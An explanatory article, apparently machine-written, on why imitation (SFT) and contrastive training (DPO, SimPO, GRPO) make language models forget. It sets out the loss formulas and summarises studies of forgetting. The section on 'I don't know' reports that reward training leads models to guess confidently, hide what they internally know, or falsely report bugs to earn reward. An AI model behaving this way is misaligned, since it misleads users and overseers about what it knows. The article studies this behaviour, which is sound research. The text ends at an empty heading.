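# What imitation and contrastive training make language models forget, and why they differ

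## What imitation and contrastive training are, and how forgetting is measured

Large language models go through two stages of training. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. In post-training, developers train the same network further so that it answers questions, follows instructions, declines certain requests or gets better at a particular kind of problem. Fine-tuning is the general name for training that starts from an existing model. It often makes the model worse at things nobody was trying to change. Researchers call this well-known side effect catastrophic forgetting.

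How much a model forgets seems to depend on the kind of fine-tuning. Imitation training, whose standard form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), only raises the probability of given answers. Contrastive training raises the probability of some answers to a prompt while lowering that of others. It includes preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and most of the reinforcement learning (RL) used for language models.

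An example from Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the overall effect of post-training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a model that has only been pretrained produces the right name and then continues with unrelated fragments of web text, while a post-trained model answers in two sentences and stops.

A single prompt can illustrate what the different methods do: "A train covers 60 km in 45 minutes. What is its average speed in km/h?" Here are four possible answers.

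- A: "45 minutes is 0.75 hours, and 60 ÷ 0.75 = 80, so 80 km/h."
- B: "It covers 20 km every 15 minutes, so 80 km/h."
- C: "60 ÷ 45 = 1.33, so 1.33 km/h."
- D: a long solution with headings, a restated formula and a boxed 80 km/h, written by a much larger model.

Suppose that the starting model, before fine-tuning, produces answers A, B and C fairly often and almost never produces D. Fine-tuning moves probability among all possible answers. Their probabilities always sum to one, so raising the probability of one answer lowers the combined probability of the others.

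### What each loss raises and lowers

Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps, each of which reduces a number called the loss. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π0 for the starting model. (The literature calls a model a "policy", hence the π.) Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the SFT loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\beta}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

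where π_β stands for whoever supplied the answers. If the training set holds answer D, every step makes D more likely, token by token. The wrong answer C appears nowhere in the formula. It will probably lose some probability, but so may A and B, and the loss contains nothing to tell the wrong answer from the two right ones.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, needs a pair for each prompt: a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Its loss is

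$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} \;-\; \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally the starting model itself, σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. Each fraction measures how far an answer has risen or fallen since training began. With A chosen and C rejected, both fractions equal 1 at the first step, so the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69, whatever the pair. The gradient shows where the model goes from there:

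$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where r̂ is β times the log of the fraction for that answer. One term pushes A up and the other pushes C down. The weight in front is large when the model has the pair in the wrong order and shrinks as the gap opens. Note that the loss depends only on the gap. It can keep falling while A and C both become less likely, provided C falls faster.

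There is a second oddity, which motivated a variant. DPO scores answers relative to the reference model, so a pair can count as correctly ordered even though the model still finds the rejected answer likelier. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that after DPO training the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. Their method, SimPO, drops the reference model and compares those averages directly:

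$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

The length of an answer in tokens is |y|, and γ is a margin by which the chosen answer has to win. SimPO also raises the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, but no term in it refers to the starting model. (The version that Shenfeld and colleagues print is simpler still: it leaves out β and the division by length, and sets the margin to 1.)

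Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method, and it needs no stored answers at all. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. For each prompt the current model writes a group of G answers, and something scores them. In most of the experiments on forgetting the score is a verifiable reward: 1 if a program finds the correct final answer, 0 if not. Each answer then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

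$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a compact form of the objective, which training maximises:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

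π_old is the model that generated the group of answers, so ρ measures how much an answer's probability has changed since then. Clipping removes the incentive to change it much further using a single batch. The last term is an optional penalty for drifting from a reference model. If the model takes only one step per batch, ρ is 1 at that step, and apart from the penalty, the update raises or lowers each answer's probability in proportion to its advantage.

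If the group is A, B, C and C, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the group is A and three copies of C, the one success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and the group has no effect. The model almost never writes answer D, so D never appears in a group and no reward makes the model more likely to write it.

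### Who wrote the answers, and whether bad ones go down

*DeepSeekMath* describes all these methods with one gradient formula. Each method takes answers from some source and multiplies the gradient that would make each answer more likely by a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 for SFT, while for GRPO it depends on the advantage and may be negative. The source and the coefficient are separate choices. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classifies methods by whether the current model writes the answers and whether the method includes a "negative gradient", a term that makes certain answers less likely.

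Answers are on-policy if they are sampled from the model at its current point in training. All other answers are off-policy, including those written by an earlier version of the same model. The table has three columns because it lists answers from earlier versions separately from other off-policy answers.

| | Someone else wrote the answers | The starting model wrote them, before training | The current model writes them, during training |
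|---|---|---|---|
| **Good answers go up, and that is all** | SFT on another model's answers | Self-SFT | REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 |
| **Good answers go up, bad ones go down** | SimPO or DPO on other models' answers | SimPO or DPO on the starting model's answers | GRPO |

SFT on a larger model's answers (top left) and GRPO (bottom right) differ in both the source of the answers and the training objective. If an experiment compares only these two, a difference in forgetting could come from either.

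Self-SFT trains the model on its own correct answers, here A and B. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) has the starting model write five answers per prompt and discards the wrong ones. This data is on-policy only for the first step, because the answers stay fixed as the model changes. Chen and colleagues also test a compromise, Iterative-SFT, in which the model writes new answers at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training prompts). "On-policy" is therefore a matter of degree, and even GRPO drifts slightly off-policy when it takes several steps on one batch.

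DPO and SimPO appear in two columns because the loss does not determine where the answer pairs come from. Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling both answers from the reference model, but they also expect people to reuse public datasets. Meng and colleagues used both approaches. In one of their set-ups, the starting model writes five answers per prompt, and a separate scoring model picks the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. Shenfeld and colleagues took both the chosen and rejected answers in their SimPO pairs from outside models. A result for DPO or SimPO is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the pairs came from.

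REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO, samples an answer and raises its probability in proportion to its reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, a wrong answer gets a coefficient of zero, so C has no effect on the update. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to sampling from the model and doing SFT on the correct answers. This version is therefore imitation training by the definition above, although it is usually classed as reinforcement learning. Many implementations also subtract the average reward, which gives wrong answers negative coefficients. Tajwar and colleagues mean this form when they list REINFORCE among the methods with a negative gradient, so REINFORCE can belong in either row, depending on whether the average is subtracted.

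### Distance and variety

Two quantities come up constantly in explanations of forgetting. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and entropy measures how widely a single distribution spreads:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},\qquad H(P)=-\sum_y P(y)\log P(y)$$

KL is zero when P and Q are identical, and it is not symmetric. Suppose the model only ever gives answers A and B to the train question, both correct. The starting model gives each answer 50% of the time. After fine-tuning, it gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. With natural logarithms, KL(π0‖π) is 0.51 and KL(π‖π0) is 0.37, and entropy has dropped from 0.69 to 0.33. Accuracy stays at 100%, so a benchmark score would not show the change.

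The asymmetry is clear when the split is 99–1. KL(π0‖π) rises to 1.61 and would grow without limit as B's probability approached zero, because it averages over the starting model's outputs. KL(π‖π0) reaches only 0.64 and can never exceed 0.69 here, because it averages over the trained model's outputs, which rarely include B.

A real language model has too many possible answers to sum over, so researchers sample answers from the first distribution and average the difference in log-probability. The distance also depends on the prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues measure it on prompts from the new task, while Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, measure it on prompts from the old tasks, which the model might be forgetting. A model could score low on one measure and high on the other.

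The vocabulary is a bigger trap. Papers speak of "forward" and "reverse" KL for two comparisons that have little to do with each other.

One comparison is between the trained model and a target, written π\*. Chen and colleagues use the terms this way. Minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising KL(π\*‖π), the forward direction, because the two differ only by the entropy of π\*, which training cannot change. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(π‖π\*), the reverse direction. Even the target changes between those two statements. In SFT it is the distribution that produced the training answers. In RL it is the starting model, reweighted by the reward r:

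$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

with Z(x) there to make the probabilities sum to one. When β is small, this target for the train question contains A and B in their old proportions and almost nothing of C.

The other comparison is between the trained model and the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues use the terms this way, with forward KL meaning KL(π0‖π) and reverse KL meaning KL(π‖π0). SFT minimises the forward KL between the target and the trained model, but it can still end up with a large forward KL between the starting model and the trained model. Lambert's chapter on regularisation uses "reverse KL" in both senses within a few pages. It is safer to write out the two distributions in order than to rely on "forward" and "reverse".

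### Putting a number on forgetting

Most studies reduce a training run to two figures. Chen and colleagues define the gain as the rise in accuracy on the target task, and the drop as the average fall in accuracy over M other tasks:

$$\Delta_{\text{gain}}=\text{Acc}(\pi,T)-\text{Acc}(\pi_0,T),\qquad \Delta_{\text{drop}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(\text{Acc}(\pi_0,T_j)-\text{Acc}(\pi,T_j)\big)$$

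An average drop in scores can hide which abilities a model lost. Suppose fine-tuning lowers a model's score by 20 points on refusing harmful requests and by 4 on general knowledge, but raises it by 12 on coding. The average drop is 4 points, which sounds mild. *TMS* (2026), a paper on making SFT more on-policy, counts every improvement as zero before averaging, which would make the drop 8 points. Neither average shows that most of the damage is to refusals, which is important to know for safety.

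Measured forgetting depends just as much on which tests go into the average. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting as any systematic drift from the starting model that harms its abilities, default behaviour or reliability in carrying out instructions. Its 28 benchmarks cover refusals, verbosity, tool use and consistency over several turns, as well as knowledge and reasoning. In one example, an 80-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on legal data, and its scores for knowledge and instruction-following barely changed while its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. All of *CapTrack*'s scores are relative to the starting model, so the same drop in points is a larger percentage loss when the starting score is lower. An 8-point fall is a 10% loss from 80 but a 40% loss from 20.

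Very small drops in benchmark scores are weak evidence of forgetting. Lambert cites a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points for most current post-training benchmarks, even when the evaluation set-up stays fixed. Large drops can also mislead, because a model that still solves the problem but no longer writes its answer in the format the grader accepts will score as if it had forgotten how to solve it.

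Researchers must also choose which runs to compare. One approach gives every method the same amount of training. Chen and colleagues train for two epochs in their main comparison, and Thede and colleagues use one epoch and a fixed configuration. This is simple and close to what a practitioner with one budget would do, but it confounds how much a method forgets with how much it has learned. Suppose that after one epoch method P has reached 70% on the new task and lost 6 points elsewhere, while method Q has reached 55% and lost 1. Q appears to forget less. But if P had also lost only 1 point when it passed 55%, Q only forgot less because it had learned less. If P had already lost 4 points by then, Q's advantage is real. The amount of work in an epoch also varies between methods. In Shenfeld and colleagues' GRPO runs, the model writes 64 answers to every prompt, whereas SFT trains on one.

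The alternative is to compare methods at equal success on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models per method, varying the learning rate, batch size and other settings, and plotted each model's accuracy on the new task against its accuracy on old tasks. For each method, they kept the points on or near the Pareto frontier, where no other run of that method does better on one axis without doing worse on the other, and drew a curve through them. Comparing the two curves at the same new-task accuracy is a fairer test of the methods themselves. However, the curves show each method at its best, using runs selected partly by their old-task scores, and a single run with default settings may fall well below its method's curve.

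The choice can decide the result. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate made Self-SFT forget less, but it then fell short on the target task even after ten epochs. Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that SFT and RL disrupted the model's internal circuits about equally when new-task scores were low, and differed only when scores were high. They trained their RL model starting from their SFT model, so the comparison is less controlled than one between two runs from the same starting model.

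## What each kind of training makes models lose

CapTrack is the broadest inventory of these losses. Thede and colleagues took seven already post-trained models with 4 to 80 billion parameters (three of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, two of Meta's Llamas and two of Google's Gemmas). They gave each model one pass of SFT (which they call instruction fine-tuning), one pass of DPO, or SFT and then DPO, on either legal or medical material. Half of the SFT examples and 60% of the preference pairs were general-purpose, since mixing in general data is a common precaution against forgetting.

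The 28 benchmarks fall into three groups. The first covers what a model can do when prompted well, such as recalling facts or solving problems in several languages. The second covers what it does by default: whether it answers, how much its answers cover, and how long they are. The third covers how reliably it follows instructions, such as calling the right tool or keeping to a constraint from earlier in the conversation. Changes in these groups should be interpreted differently, because a model that stops using bullet points by default can still write them.

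### SFT against DPO under matched conditions

The main runs used different data and learning rates for SFT and DPO, so Thede and colleagues also compared the two with the same number of examples, mix of domains, learning rate and batch size. Scores fell by 12.66% on average after SFT and by 2.71% after DPO, close to DPO's 2.43% drop in the main runs.

All the models trained on the same fixed datasets, so SFT and DPO both used answers the models hadn't written themselves. The gap therefore can't be due to only one method using the model's own writing. It probably has more to do with the losses themselves, through either DPO's rejected answers or its frozen reference model.

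The DPO training may have combined contrast with some imitation, because its settings include a coefficient of 0.2 labelled "RPO". In common training software, this coefficient adds a small amount of the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer. Even so, DPO training made the model lose far less than SFT alone did.

DPO didn't learn less than SFT in the main legal runs, so learning less doesn't explain why it forgot less there. Scores on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, rose by an average of 4.3% across the seven models after DPO and 2.3% after SFT. The medical results were worse for DPO. On a test of whether a passage describes a cause or only a correlation, SFT improved all seven models, while DPO made two of them worse, one by 45%.

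### Which losses recur across model families

SFT reduced multilingual ability more than any other ability. Multilingual scores fell by as much as 29.4%, in the Llama models after legal SFT, compared with around 9% after DPO. Knowledge and skills scores fell by 11.3% in the Gemma models, mostly because of losses in maths and code. Reading comprehension and faithfulness to a source text hardly changed in any model family.

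Default behaviour often changed more than ability did. These are Thede and colleagues' averages for each family, with one row on following instructions for comparison:

| Change after SFT on legal data | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Share of the expected content covered | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
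| Attempting a request whose question is missing | −17.5% | −54.9% | no such fall |
| Following explicit instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

The models wrote fewer and shorter sentences, and the length of their answers varied less. A law firm might welcome that, and Thede and colleagues call such changes drift rather than damage. But the shorter answers may also have been less useful. In blind comparisons, a language model judged medical advice from each fine-tuned model against advice from its starting model. After SFT on medical data, all seven fine-tuned models lost to their starting models, winning between 9% and 42% of the comparisons. After DPO, all seven won, which is less surprising because the preference data contained pairs of this kind.

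For the row about missing questions, Thede and colleagues cut the last 100 tokens from long prompts that end in a question, so the model saw the material but not the question. The best response is to point out that the question is missing, but the score only separates attempts to respond from refusals, and a lower score means more refusals. Some of Gemma's 54.9% "loss" could therefore be a reasonable increase in caution. Other researchers consider it good for a model to decline unanswerable questions, and they count the loss of that behavior as forgetting.

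Running DPO after SFT reversed some of the losses. Llama's deficit in following instructions shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage of expected content went from 14.1% below the starting model to 4.8% above it. Consistency over several turns only partly recovered. A behaviour that returns after one pass over different data was probably suppressed rather than erased. But Thede and colleagues warn that a recovered score may reflect a superficial fix such as padding, and a model can easily raise its coverage by writing more.

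Few of these patterns hold in all three families. In every family, SFT caused larger average losses than DPO and made models worse at citing the right source, by 4.6% to 8.2%. The collapse in length and formatting barely affected Qwen, while the multilingual damage affected Llama and Qwen but left Gemma almost unharmed. DPO worsened tool use only in Qwen, by 5.3%. These results aren't enough to conclude that Qwen is more resistant to forgetting, because nobody outside the companies knows how the models' earlier post-training differed, and the same drop in points is a smaller percentage loss for a model that starts with a higher score.

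DPO can also cause forgetting in a way that SFT doesn't, because it lowers the probability of rejected answers. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) taught a model new facts, then ran DPO with reference answers as chosen and the model's own answers as rejected. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the reference answers mainly in style. Standard DPO made these correct answers less likely too, and it failed to improve accuracy.

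Thede and colleagues ran only a preliminary test of reinforcement learning, on three mid-sized models and 41,000 legal examples. They used GRPO with a learned reward model (a network that scores answers) rather than a verifiable reward. The average loss was about 4%, close to DPO's. Abilities and default behaviour changed little, but the Llama model got noticeably worse at following instructions and keeping to an output format. With one model per family, the test cannot establish whether this decline was due to Llama, GRPO or the reward used. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), training two Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on maths problems barely changed their scores for instruction-following and general knowledge.

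### Models fine-tuned for a single job

Losses can be much larger when the training data is narrower than CapTrack's. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 SFT models with their starting models. Sixteen were popular downloads, eight for maths and eight for coding. Tang and colleagues trained the other three to estimate a meal's nutritional content from a description.

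General capabilities fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points. On IFEval, a test of following explicit formatting instructions, the maths models dropped from 71.3% to 52.7% and the coding models from 75.0% to 45.1%. One 14-billion-parameter coding model lost 73.4 points on conversational question answering. On maths problems with constraints on the form of the answer, the models solved more problems (65.0%, up from 40.6%) but met the constraints less often (21.3%, down from 50.1%).

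The nutrition models are the extreme case. Qwen3-8B recognised 99.6% of non-food queries as unrelated to food before fine-tuning, but only 10.7% afterwards. A model like this answers most of the rest, even a bare greeting, with an amount of carbohydrate. Qwen3-8B did worst of the three models, whose average fell from 98.8% to 22.6%. The rate at which the models replied in the user's language also fell, from 77.3% to 1.9%, even though the prompt asked them to do so.

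These two nutrition results greatly increase the 33.2-point average loss. That figure is a plain average over eleven rows of results, two of which come from the three nutrition models. Without those two rows, the average is 23.7 points. That is still a heavy loss, but some of it reflects the format of the answers rather than their content. For instance, the multilingual maths score, which fell from 90.6% to 50.2%, counts only answers that begin with the right prefix. Tang and colleagues also tested no models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning, so their results show how bad SFT can get, but not how much worse it is than the alternatives.

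The nutrition results seem to conflict with another of CapTrack's findings. When CapTrack replaced its legal data with Tülu 3, a broad public collection, models forgot some abilities more and others less, with no overall improvement. Removing the general half of the legal mixture had similarly mixed effects. A likely explanation is that the legal data was narrow in subject but varied in form. It included summaries, questions about documents and analyses of cases, whereas a nutrition model learns to give one kind of reply to everything. Qwen3-8B's collapse suggests that the stability of the Qwen models in CapTrack does not carry over to data like the nutrition set.

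### How reinforcement learning discourages "I don't know"

The best-documented loss from reinforcement learning is the tendency to reply that a question can't be answered. If a user asks "A train covers 60 km. What is its average speed?", a good response is that the time is missing. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, all of them answerable. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm GRPO is based on. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

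After training, all four models gave that reply to unanswerable questions less often on all three test sets, two of maths problems and one of factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate, for example, fell from an already low 30% to 8% on maths word problems.

The reward is enough to explain this. A correct answer earned 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", earned 0. If GRPO, which is easier to follow than PPO, samples one right answer, two wrong ones and one "I don't know", only the right answer gets a positive advantage. The other three get the same negative advantage, so training pushes down "I don't know" as strongly as the wrong answers, and no training problem ever makes it more likely.

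Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a more general rule. Let "I don't know" earn b and a right answer earn r, and let p be the fraction of attempts that the model gets right. An attempt earns pr on average. Since GRPO compares each answer with the group's average, it favours attempting the problem when

$$p\,r > b$$

and giving up when b is larger. The usual verifiable reward sets b to zero, which makes guessing the better policy however rarely it succeeds. Setting b to 0.3 and r to 1 would push towards "I don't know" only on problems that the model solves less than 30% of the time, at least in principle. In practice an update on one problem spills over into others.

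Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven set-ups. In one, a small Qwen model could answer grade-school maths problems or take a fixed reward for saying "I don't know". In others, the model got the fixed reward for a different unchecked claim, such as "this program is correct". No run with pr above b ended with the model abandoning its attempts for the fixed reward. In some runs with pr slightly below b, the model also kept making attempts, because training raised its success rate before it had given up. When the reward for finding bugs was too high, with pr at three times b, two code models made the opposite error and called about half of the correct programs buggy.

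The models seem to retain knowledge that they no longer express. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's logic tasks, training led a model to claim that statements followed from the given facts when they didn't. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could still separate true claims from false ones, even though they had fitted it before the training began. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally register that a problem is unsolvable but don't say so. In these cases the models lose a behaviour, which may be easier to restore than knowledge.

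*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) supports the link to reinforcement learning. It collected 20 datasets of questions that a model should sometimes decline to answer and tested the Tülu 3 models on them, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. At both 8 and 70 billion parameters, SFT and then DPO mostly made the models better at abstaining, but the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, made them worse. Abstention on questions with missing context also dropped sharply during SFT, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions.

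In the best-known result from Kirichenko and colleagues, abstention fell by an average of 24% after "reasoning fine-tuning". The two models behind that figure, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, both learned to reason through SFT on another model's worked solutions, so it isn't evidence about reinforcement learning. Their reasoning often expressed uncertainty, but they gave a definite answer anyway. Imitation can evidently reduce abstention too, if the answers being imitated always reach a conclusion.

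In a later and broader comparison, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning and ordinary instruction-following versions of models from six families. The reasoning versions had a wider gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained. The researchers attribute the wider gap to the reasoning training, but that training combined SFT and reinforcement learning differently from one family to the next, so this comparison separates the causes no better than the earlier one.

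Reinforcement learning can also teach models to abstain if the reward encourages it. Tsvilodub and colleagues used GRPO to reward models for noticing missing information and not continuing at length afterwards, and abstention improved by 14.7% on average. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a reward that gives partial credit for declining an unanswerable question, gives more for identifying what is missing, and penalises declining a solvable one.

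Shi and colleagues found an easier fix, which was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and reward "I don't know" on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then gave that answer on 85% of the unanswerable word problems, up from 8%, but its score on ordinary grade-school maths fell five points. A smaller maths model reached only 4%, and improved substantially only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of the data.

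Shi and colleagues' most striking result is also their least convincing. The same Qwen model, trained only on maths, went from 9% to 99% on unanswerable factual questions, which they take as a sign that it learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge. But all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that had started saying "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored just as well.

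Reinforcement learning can also weaken other behaviours that the reward ignores. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that models' disclosure of their own failures is unstable under reinforcement learning. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), GRPO on greatest common divisors lowered refusal rates by 16.9 or 6.1 points, depending on the model's pretraining.

### Released models forget less than experiments suggest

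Post-trained models are still useful despite these losses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of released models, each pair being a model before and after some stage of training. It found far less forgetting than is reported in the literature on continual learning, where researchers typically train a model on one task after another.

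Their measure is stricter than a difference in averages. They count the share of individual questions that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards, on the grounds that knowing one president doesn't make up for forgetting another. Most of the tests are multiple-choice, so they also subtract the flips that lucky guessing would produce. If F is the raw share of such flips, k is the number of options, and a is the accuracy before or after training, then

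$$F_{\text{true}}=\max\!\left(F-\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\;0\right)$$

The fraction estimates how many questions the starting model got right by luck. Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option questions both before and after training, but 12% of the questions went from right to wrong and another 12% went from wrong to right. Average accuracy shows no forgetting. To correct the 12% loss for luck, multiply the fraction, here 0.067, by the error rate of 0.2 and subtract the result, 1.3%, which leaves 10.7%.

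By this measure, instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, concentrated in questions about culture and general knowledge, and produced sizeable gains in maths. Training base models to reason caused similar forgetting and larger gains. Training instruction-tuned models on a small amount of reasoning data changed almost nothing. With more data the results varied, and the clearest failures were again models trained on narrow data. The OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on competitive programming, showed consistently high forgetting, while the OpenThinker models, trained on a broader mix, mostly stayed in the low-to-moderate range. Some of the coding models' loss came from how they formatted answers, such as giving a number when the question asked for a letter or burying the answer in Python code.

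"Low to moderate" forgetting can be more serious than the phrase suggests. Harmon and colleagues call forgetting moderate when it affects 10% to 20% of questions, while Thede and colleagues call a 10% fall in a score "major". These measures differ because Harmon and colleagues count losses without subtracting gains, but the studies also disagree partly because they use different words to describe the size of a loss. Harmon and colleagues also score only whether answers are right, so a model whose answers became terse but stayed correct would show no loss.

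Some of the remaining gap may come from how carefully people choose training settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) revisits the SFT experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues, and reports that settings with similar gains on the new task can differ substantially in how much the model retains. It also describes trouble reproducing the extent of SFT forgetting originally reported, even with settings chosen only for the new task. Companies that release models have good reason to look for settings that cause less forgetting, and their failures probably never become public.

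Harmon and colleagues don't report SFT and reinforcement learning separately, because they found the two behaved similarly. This is weak evidence against a simple rule that imitation causes forgetting and reinforcement learning doesn't, since the model pairs they compared differ in data, scale and starting model. For example, Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, forgot almost nothing, but it also barely improved on the maths benchmarks it was trained for, so its low forgetting is hard to attribute to the training method.

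Model size doesn't reliably predict forgetting either. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models usually forgot somewhat less, but Thede and colleagues found no consistent trend except in citing sources, where small models did worse.

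## Training on the model's own answers, fresh or stale

SFT usually trains a model to copy answers that someone else wrote, while reinforcement learning trains it on answers it has just written itself. If this explains the difference in forgetting, SFT on a model's own answers should cause almost no forgetting. Experiments have mostly contradicted this prediction, at least for the most obvious form of such training, although a short derivation makes it look plausible.

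### What a model can learn from its own samples

Suppose a model answers a prompt many times and then trains on everything it wrote, right or wrong. The average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

Training a model on its own fresh answers doesn't change it on average, because the probabilities of all answers always sum to one and no change to the parameters can alter that sum. For the train question, say the model gives the right answers A and B 30% of the time each and the wrong answer C 40% of the time, and that each answer has one adjustable score. Training on A raises A's score by 0.7 (one minus its probability), and training on B or C lowers it by 0.3. Since A comes up 30% of the time and the other two 70%, the average change to A's score is 0.3 × 0.7 −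 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.

Now discard the wrong answers. If r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla\sum_y r(x,y)\,\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla\,\Pr(\text{correct}\mid x)$$

SFT on fresh, correct answers therefore raises the success rate directly, and is equivalent to REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1. In the example, A and B each get an average push of +0.12 and C gets −0.24, even though C is no longer in the training data. With fresh samples, subtracting a positive constant from every reward gives wrong answers negative coefficients but leaves the average update unchanged, because the constant multiplies a gradient that averages zero. It does change how noisy the updates are.

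Both results hold only while the current model generates the answers. After the first update, the stored answers come from the starting model π0 rather than the current model π, and the loss pulls π towards a fixed target, which is π0 with its wrong answers removed. In the example, the target is 50% A and 50% B. Reinforcement learning with a very weak KL penalty has the same target. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) adds that without negative examples, the loss pulls a model towards whatever produced the data, which limits its progress until it generates new answers. Given one prompt and unlimited samples, training on stale data should keep the model close to π0.

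Real training sets are much smaller. If a model answers A and B equally often, five samples can't split evenly, and more than a third of the time they will split 4–1 or 5–0. Training then pulls the model towards whichever answer happened to be sampled more often. The problem is worse with full-length answers, because a model will rarely write the same 200 tokens twice, and the loss is lowest when it reproduces the stored answers word for word. During the first epoch, these sampling errors differ from prompt to prompt and partly cancel. The second epoch reuses the same answers, so it pushes the model in the same directions again. SFT also keeps updating the model on prompts it already gets right every time, where fresh samples would give an average gradient of zero.

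All of this concerns the training prompts. Forgetting happens on other prompts, which share the same parameters and which nothing in the loss protects.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that SFT on Qwen3-32B's own outputs lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. Thinking Machines attributes this first to noise in the early updates, which made the data slightly off-policy, and then to the gap that grew as the model changed and the dataset stayed fixed.

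### Self-SFT against answers written during training

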